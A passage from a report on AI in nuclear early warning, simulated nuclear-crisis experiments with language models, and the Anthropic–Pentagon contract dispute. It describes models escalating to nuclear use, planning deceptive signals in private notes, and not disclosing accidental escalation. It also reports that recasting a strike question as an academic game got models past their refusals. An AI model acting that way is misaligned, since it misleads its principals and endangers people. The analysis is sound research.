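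Requiring both models to agree also makes the system more likely to miss an attack. If each model independently detects 99 percent of real attacks, the combined system will detect only about 98 percent. A majority vote among three models avoids this. With the same error rates and full independence, the majority would miss about 0.03 percent of real attacks and raise false alarms for about 0.03 percent of harmless events. That advantage also shrinks if the models share errors.

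A radar is a better check than a second model because sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite won't cause one in a radar. Suppose a ground radar in the earlier example confirms 99 percent of the real attacks that the satellites detect and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of their false alarms. Confirmation by the radar would then raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent, but operators would have to wait for it.

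Voting among models may still be a cheap improvement if the models come from different suppliers and learned from different data. Engineers can measure part of the benefit by running all the models on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together. A warning agency should also run a harder test, in which a team acting as the enemy looks for a signal that deceives every model.

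### Automation bias and polished briefings

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is an old problem in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews were trained to trust it. SIPRI argues that understanding how a system works does not always protect operators from this bias, because they may lack the time to check a complex result.

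Hays uses a different case, the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He presents it as a warning about speed, and the US Navy's investigation supports that reading. The investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. A few more minutes might have helped the crew, but better software would not have, because the display was already correct.

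Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that officers who rely on AI would lose the skills they need when it fails. Some hoped that AI might correct human biases by presenting the facts more evenly. The same system could have both effects, so armed forces would have to test officers with and without it, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

A less obvious problem is that AI can remove uncertainty and options from written briefings. For example, an analyst might report that enemy missile launchers "may have" left their base, based on one blurred image. If a language model drops the "may have" when summarizing the report, another program could treat the departure as a fact and rank possible responses to it. The leader would still make the final decision, but would receive three well-written options that all assume the launchers have moved. The most important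 option, waiting for a better image, would be missing.

Shanahan fears that AI-generated text could reach nuclear planners unnoticed, and he wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. He also judged that language models were too brittle and opaque for this work. They have improved a great deal since he wrote, so that judgement may be out of date, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on it, because even an accurate summary leaves things out.

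A leader could not learn from disclosure alone what is missing. Hays suggests displays that set out the trade-offs in several scenarios, including diplomatic responses, instead of a yes-or-no choice. Rules could also require a briefing to include the original evidence for its main claims, any disagreement among analysts, and what would happen if the leader waited ten minutes. Each addition takes time to read, so staff would have to practise with the format before a crisis.

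### Better warning and more time

The case for AI in early warning is that leaders would get clearer information sooner. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could leave time for longer conferences with more participants. Agahi adds that analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite and radar data in a crisis, and that technical faults have caused several past nuclear false alarms. Software that recognises a failing sensor would therefore address a known danger. Leaders who trust their warning system may also be more willing to wait when the evidence is unclear.

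The main objection is that saving analysts time does not guarantee leaders more time. Participants in the workshop warned that quick AI analysis could encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. If analysts finish four minutes early, a president can use those minutes to think, but advisers may treat the early answer as a reason to act early.

Governments can also gain time without AI. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for the first explosions, or until the attack is over, before deciding whether to retaliate. Waiting could extend the time to decide from minutes to hours, while faster data fusion would save a few minutes at most. But the country might lose missiles in silos that it could have launched on warning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it, and participants in its workshop knew of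 no American guidance for doing so.

Hays ranks possible uses of AI by how much damage a failure could do. Predictive maintenance and training simulators are low risk. Sorting and prioritising information in a command centre is medium risk, because it can bias what leaders see. Threat assessments that come from unverified models and reduce the time humans have to decide are high risk, as is any launch without human authorisation. The ranking is his own judgement, without probabilities, but it is consistent with the scarcity of data for testing the riskier uses. Antennas break often enough for engineers to learn whether a maintenance program works, but nobody can check a prediction of how an enemy would respond to a nuclear strike.

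### Military AI outside nuclear command

A June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describes two ways AI could influence a nuclear decision even if a country kept it entirely out of nuclear command.

One risk comes from decision-support systems, which are programs that gather, rank or summarise information, or suggest actions, for a person who makes the decision. If such a system helps one army choose conventional targets faster, the other side has less time to understand each attack. Assessments from the same systems also reach political leaders, who may mistake a guess about the enemy's intentions for a finding. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi says this greatly reduced the time targeting took.

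AI could also make conventional weapons better at finding and destroying nuclear forces, which would add to governments' fear of a disarming strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, but worry more about smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The danger of using AI in early warning and nuclear decision support depends on how each country organises its forces. A country that can launch within minutes of a warning has little time to discover that a rushed assessment was wrong, while one that stores its warheads away from its missiles has longer. Requiring several people to approve a launch also gives someone a chance to object.

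The argument is plausible, but SIPRI offers no case in which conventional military AI brought a country closer to nuclear use, and it describes the subject as underexplored. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British Foreign Office, finds that AI can improve coordination and decisions in non-nuclear command systems, but that current trends in these systems are, as a whole, potentially destabilising. Nuclear and conventional systems may also become harder to distinguish. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command says that AI must link missile defences with tracking satellites and interceptors. Such satellites can also warn of a nuclear attack.

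AI-generated disinformation could also distort nuclear decisions, even if no armed force used AI. The best recent example is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. After militants killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, India blamed Pakistan, and the two countries later attacked each other for four days before a ceasefire on 10 May. Global Voices (2025) reported that AI-generated videos and images spread confusion and mistrust on both sides.

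These fakes spread beyond social media. Wan writes that mainstream news outlets in both countries broadcast artificially generated material that supported false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. India's chief of defence staff said that his forces had spent 15 percent of their time countering fake news. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that misinformation and disinformation had reached unprecedented levels and still obscured what had happened, although much of it may not have involved AI.

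Wan argues that the fakes could easily have prolonged the fighting, and that a direct nuclear confrontation was possible. He does not show that they misled either government, and the ceasefire came quickly. The episode is good evidence that AI-made falsehoods can reach national television during a fight between nuclear powers, but it does little to show that they can change a nuclear decision. The danger would be greatest if a convincing fake appeared alongside an ambiguous warning. A missile can cross from one country to the other in minutes, leaving very little time to disprove a video.

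### Where the nuclear-armed states stand in 2026

The United States has said more than any other country about AI and its nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions. He promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points.

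Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, including work on the cybersecurity of NC3. The Pentagon's priorities are reassuring about automated launch, but less so about the risk that SIPRI describes, because planning and intelligence analysis are the uses most likely to influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3.

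Chinese military researchers are worried about American AI. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر* ("Beijing sounds the alarm"), an Emirati newspaper's account of a New York Times investigation, describes a review of more than a hundred Chinese studies. The researchers warn that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's missiles, and could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Because AI does not shorten missile flight times, the lower figure makes sense only as a fear about how soon China would have to act to save its launchers. In a study this year, researchers from two Chinese military institutes warned against rushing to rely on AI, because it could amplify false data in a crisis. China's government may not share these researchers' views. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*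 cites Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who sees signs that China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

Much less is publicly known about the other seven nuclear-armed states. Just over half of the nine have pledged to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

| State | AI or automation in nuclear forces | What affects the time or authority to decide |
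|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule-based software in early warning; machine learning in development | Can launch on warning; the president alone decides |
| Russia | Reportedly keeps Perimeter, a Cold War system for passing on launch orders if an attack kills the leaders; its Poseidon nuclear torpedo will reportedly steer itself | Can launch on warning; the president alone decides |
| China | Military researchers study AI and warn of its errors | Promises not to use nuclear weapons first; usually stores warheads apart from launchers; may require a collective decision |
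| France | Little public information | Does not launch on warning; the president alone decides |
| Britain | Little public information | Keeps a missile submarine at sea; the prime minister's sealed letters guide its captain if all communications fail |
| India | Little public information | Promises not to use nuclear weapons first; usually stores warheads apart from launchers |
| Pakistan | Little public information | Makes no promise against first use; missiles from India could arrive within minutes |
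| Israel | Little public information; uses AI to recommend conventional targets | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Little public information | A 2022 law allows a pre-emptive strike, and orders an automatic one if an attack endangers the nuclear command |

The North Korean law doesn't specify that a machine would launch the automatic strike, and it may mean only that officers have standing orders. Other governments can't easily check which is true. Participants in the American workshop feared that a state that knows little about a rival's system might assume the worst, for example that the rival had connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles. In a crisis, that belief could lead the state to raise its alert level even if the rival had automated nothing.

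## Experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises

There is no public record of a language model advising leaders during a nuclear crisis, so researchers study simulated crises. A typical experiment gives a model a briefing about a country, its rival and their dispute, along with a list of actions that runs from concessions to nuclear attack. The model selects an action and generates an explanation. In a game with several turns, a program calculates the result, adds it to the briefing and prompts the model for its next move. Researchers score the actions by severity to compare how far each model escalates.

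### The 2024 experiments

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had each of five models run eight fictional countries through three scenarios. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a base version of GPT-4, which lacked the later training that makes a chatbot cautious. They weighted violent and nuclear actions far more heavily than threats or sanctions when scoring escalation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The base model was the most erratic, and its explanation for one move resembled the opening text of *Star Wars*.

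Those experiments had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. An unsigned skyresearch blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, gives the number of experts as 214. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), summarising the study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models would use nuclear weapons sooner than people would.

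### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the experiment that drew the most attention. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) matched Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. In each game, the two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear force, and the other had a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

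On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The menu had 30 actions, which the models saw only as descriptions. Payne scored them on a hidden scale:

- 0 meant returning to the starting positions, with eight kinds of concession below it.
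- 125 meant announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.
- 450 meant a limited nuclear strike on a military target.
- 850 meant threatening to destroy major cities.
- 1,000 meant full-scale nuclear war.

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both sides' forces. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, in which the program raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

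Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
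| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions close to what it had announced | 72% | 50% | 75% |

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it held back while its rivals took territory, and it reached 450 in only one of its six appearances, compared with every appearance under a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one framing may be dangerous under another.

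He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and the scenarios differ considerably in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the regime faced destruction and that all options must be considered. All three cases of full-scale war came from these two scenarios. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining rights, where losing did not threaten the country's survival, so alarming language can't be the whole explanation. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline itself matters.

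### What the 95 percent counts

Press reports said that the models had turned to nuclear threats, or to nuclear weapons, in 95 percent of games. Payne uses the figure in one passage for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and in another for the share that "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher.

| What happened | Games out of 21 |
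|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal | 21 |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached 450 or higher | 20 (95%) |
| At least one side reached 850 or higher | 16 (76%) |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 3, of which 2 were accidents |

Two of the actions from 450 upwards, at 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be somewhat below 20. The only game that stayed under 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

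Counting by game also makes the models seem to choose nuclear weapons more routinely than they did. An average game contained about 31 individual moves. If each move independently had a 9 percent chance of scoring 450 or more, about 95 percent of games would include at least one such move. According to a critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, one of Payne's charts shows that even the most aggressive model chose such actions in at most 11 percent of its moves. The count by game is still the better guide to danger, since a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

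The same post objects that accidents could only make an action more severe. The 46 accidents, spread over 18 games, caused two of the three full-scale wars. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes. Gemini deliberately chose the third war. The objection is fair regarding the wars, but GPT-5.2's choices were already very dangerous before the program made them worse.

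Some coverage lost these distinctions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but uses the figure in both senses in its text. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 percent and reported that no model had chosen all-out war. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 446* that the models used nuclear weapons more often than humans did in the same scenarios, but Payne's study had no human players.

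Summaries of the study also misstate the finding that threats rarely worked. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents backed down 25 percent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives the same figure. In the full paper, the 25 percent covers every nuclear-level action, including mere signals. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

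### Signals and deception

While the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. When it chose actions between 200 and 500, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. Its private notes suggest that it planned this. In one, it wrote that the rival probably expected restraint, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Gemini did more than it had announced about as often as it did less, and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

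This is good evidence that models can write and follow a deceptive plan when a game allows it. It is less clear how much the deception achieved. According to Payne's description of the decision process, a rival saw each announcement only on the following turn, together with the action that had taken place. A false announcement could therefore shape a model's reputation, but it couldn't mislead anyone about the move it described. One of Payne's main examples is also weaker than it looks. He lists GPT-5.2's final move in one game as an announcement of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, but the model had chosen 725, as announced, and an accident raised the action to 1,000.

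More worryingly, no model explicitly told its rival when an accident had caused an unintended escalation, although the prompts invited models to do so. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which is how inadvertent escalation would begin.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 moves. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a side that acted less forcefully than its rival lost territory, and territory decided who won.

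### A larger test with single decisions

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models in August 2026, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. They asked each model for one decision at a time instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

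In the escalation scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent, but also the highest rate of not escalating at all.

The models often answered the same question differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike significantly raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models,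 by 4 to 8 percentage points.

These figures are compatible with Payne's because they cover single answers, while his cover whole games. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each move, nearly half of games with 31 independent moves would include a nuclear strike. Payne's rules also gave his models something to win by escalating, while Jensen and colleagues only asked for a recommendation.

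### How much the setting decides

Small changes to a prompt can affect whether a model answers and what it recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game between two fictional countries. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and launching a strike destroyed it and won the game. Jensen and colleagues reported that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English.

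The choice of answers offered to a model also affects the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed menu therefore leaves out some of the caution that a written answer would contain, although most of the alternatives were close to a listed option.

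In response to the charge that his Cold War setting steered the results, Payne says that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under identical rules. He did not test rules that rewarded a negotiated settlement, so these differences don't show how all three would have behaved under them. He describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial, calls 21 games too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and says that such simulations need calibrating against human reasoning.

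The models' training material is another likely influence. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Models also learn from public statements in which governments exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Novels and films may push models the same way, since a crisis that ends quietly is less dramatic, but none of these experiments measured the effect of fiction.

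Nothing is at stake for a model in a game, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players don't face real destruction either, so a fair comparison would put people and models through the same game. Without that comparison, it is impossible to conclude from Payne's results that the models are more aggressive than people. Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models produce data about models, not about how human leaders would behave. They would rather use models to write scenarios, suggest an enemy's likely responses to human players, and analyse the notes afterwards. Payne largely accepts the distinction and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he is concerned that models are starting to support the people who make them.

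### Testing a model as an adviser

Playing a leader and summarising reports for one are different tasks, so a model's aggression in a game may not indicate how well it summarises. It could refuse every nuclear option and still leave a crucial doubt out of a summary. Jensen and colleagues found that behaviour doesn't carry over reliably even between similar tasks. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Shanahan worried that AI outside nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in their information, and a game in which the model makes the decisions can't test that.

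Jensen and colleagues call for experiments on people working with models, and for tests of complete systems with the documents and instructions they would have in use. One such experiment could give officers the same set of intelligence reports on an ambiguous crisis and assign them at random to four groups:

- officers who read only the reports;
- officers who also get a summary by human staff;
- officers who also get an accurate summary by a model;
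- officers who also get a model's summary with a planted error, such as a missing "may have" or one source counted twice.

The experiment would include a group with a human-written summary because any summary might change a decision, whoever wrote it. Each officer would estimate the chance of an attack, list the options worth considering and recommend one. The researchers would also record which officers went back to the original reports. Because the researchers wrote those reports, they would know what the evidence supported and could judge which estimates were better. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues could judge a choice between a threat and a strike in this way.

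Such a trial would need many officers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of those reading only the reports would recommend raising the alert level. Researchers would need about 290 officers in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rate of 30 percent in the other group, at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 80 in each would be enough to detect a rate of 40 percent. Giving every officer several different crises would reduce these numbers and show whether officers learn to catch the model's mistakes or come to trust it more.

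## Buying AI for defence: what contracts decide

Armed forces could run a trial of that kind before adopting a model as a nuclear adviser. But they may never see a reason to, because a model can end up influencing nuclear decisions through purchases that nobody thought of as nuclear.

### How an ordinary purchase comes to matter

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a language model to summarise reports on foreign railways. Missile launchers sometimes travel by rail, so one summary goes to analysts who follow a rival's nuclear forces, and a sentence from it ends up in a briefing at Strategic Command. No one had to approve the use of AI in nuclear planning, because the agency bought an office tool and the analysts only received a document.

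Shared platforms make this more likely, because one contract can serve hundreds of offices and the official who signs it can't know every use that follows. The Pentagon has its own platform for commercial models, GenAI.mil. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff on classified networks reach Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and software from Palantir, a defence contractor.

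The railway analysts may have tested their model carefully, but only one version of it. If the platform's managers replace that version with a newer model that drops more caveats, the nuclear analysts downstream may never find out.

The Pentagon also relied on very few suppliers. In February 2026, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy cites a defence official who expected removing Claude to be enormously painful. When the Pentagon banned Claude, it gave its own offices six months to stop using the model and continued to use it in the war against Iran. Other contractors had built Claude into their own products, so a fault in the model could have appeared in several tools that looked unrelated.

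### What a contract can fix

A purchase contract can settle many of these matters in advance. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes the arrangements for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers.

| Term | What it can settle | Claude Gov |
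|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which tasks the supplier forbids, and which need separate approval | Anthropic banned two uses but had no technical means of enforcing the ban |
| Testing | Who tests the model, and on what cases | The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model; Anthropic did not supervise them |
| Change control | Whether the supplier can alter the model after delivery | A delivered model stays the same; Anthropic has to supply a new one to change it |
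| Logs | Who records the questions and answers, and who can read them | Software scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could see neither prompts nor scores |
| Continuity | How much notice each side gives, and who helps with the handover | Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier |
| Shut-off | Who can stop the system | Anthropic could not |

The last row depends on whose computers run the model. Anthropic hands over a copy of Claude Gov, so it can't access the model afterwards. It can withdraw models it runs itself, as it did in June 2026 under an export-control order, and SpaceX can likewise cut off Starlink. A military buyer that wants to avoid being cut off has to run its own copy, and then needs staff who can recognise a misbehaving model and stop it.

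None of these contract terms applies once a summary produced by the model is passed to another agency. To protect nuclear planners, the buyer would also have to record which offices receive the model's output, and test each replacement model on those offices' work before switching them to it.

### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work, after 18 months of vetting, while those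 limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to do either and already had to obey the law. They objected to a supplier setting conditions on military operations. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one official told Albergotti. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

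The argument did not cover the most likely nuclear danger, which is AI summarising intelligence for nuclear planners. Anthropic's terms would have allowed Claude to do this as long as people made the decisions, and "all lawful uses" would have allowed it too.

### The hypothetical missile attack

During the negotiations, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States. Accounts of the exchange conflict. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Michael asked about hypersonic missiles in early December and that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, places the meeting in January and describes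 the weapon as an intercontinental missile. In that story, a defence official summed up Amodei's reply as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic called these accounts "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence.

Michael later gave the California court a declaration about a meeting on 4 December. In the passage the judge quotes, he said the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits, but he did not mention missiles. Both sides may be describing parts of the same conversation. Anthropic may have offered to consider exceptions by phone while regarding missile defence as already permitted. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits.

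Missile defence uses interceptors to destroy incoming missiles, whereas launching American nuclear weapons requires an order from the president. Neither side proposed giving Claude any part in that order. The Pentagon told the Post that a human would remain in the loop and that it was not considering a policy of leaving the decision to AI. But missile defence and nuclear warning share sensors, so a mistaken assessment made for the interceptors could reach the president.

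If Amodei did suggest a phone call, it was a poor answer, because such an attack leaves only minutes to respond. A sentence in the contract would have answered the question beforehand.

### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the government needs it.

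Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft, writing that "we are very close here". The same day, Anthropic received formal designations, dated 3 March, under two laws.

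OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the deadline passed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon's law and policy already reflected these principles, which may be why the Pentagon could accept them from OpenAI. Duffy also lists a limit on high-stakes automated decisions. This limit is the closest either company came to addressing nuclear decision support, but it would not cover a misleading summary written for a person who then makes the decision.

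OpenAI's only means of enforcing its limits, Duffy points out, is to end the contract. Anthropic had assumed that it could walk away too.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used its models, Axios' *Anthropic* reported. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and in California it backed away from the claim.

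According to Anthropic's brief, quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Hegseth then emphasised a different fear, that Anthropic would secretly train limits into a model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

That fear is harder to dismiss, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will do so without anyone intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. Testing can reduce the risk. If engineers try 3,000 realistic requests and the model refuses none, they can be about 95 percent confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000. But that confidence applies only to requests like those they tried, and a nuclear crisis would probably produce different ones.

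Other suppliers' models raise the same problem. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument in the California case was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The ban also affected the NNSA, the weapons laboratories' parent agency, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. The NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used the company's AI. Salem reports that the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic.

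The laboratories had more than one AI supplier. OpenAI had agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the three weapons laboratories to share, and Lawrence Livermore had offered Claude to about 10,000 staff that summer. The laboratories could therefore replace Claude for much of their ordinary research, but Anthropic could not so easily replace the NNSA specialists who tested its models. A dispute over drones and surveillance had interrupted their joint work against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though neither side objected to that work.

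A California judge suspended Trump's order on 26 March. The later appeals ruling concerns only the Pentagon's supply chain, so it does not prevent the NNSA from working with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had punished it for criticising official policy. She struck down the designation but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

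The other case concerned a 2018 law with broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Lin had concluded the opposite from much the same events.

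Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, such as sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that disagrees with the defence secretary must give in or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the court's reasoning could extend to ordinary commercial terms. A supplier might also count as a risk because it can send out software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A government has good reason to worry about both powers in a system that affects nuclear forces, but it could usually remove them by negotiating the contract, without labelling the supplier a risk.

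On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners against every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the petition in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect until the court acts.

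### Who should set the limits?

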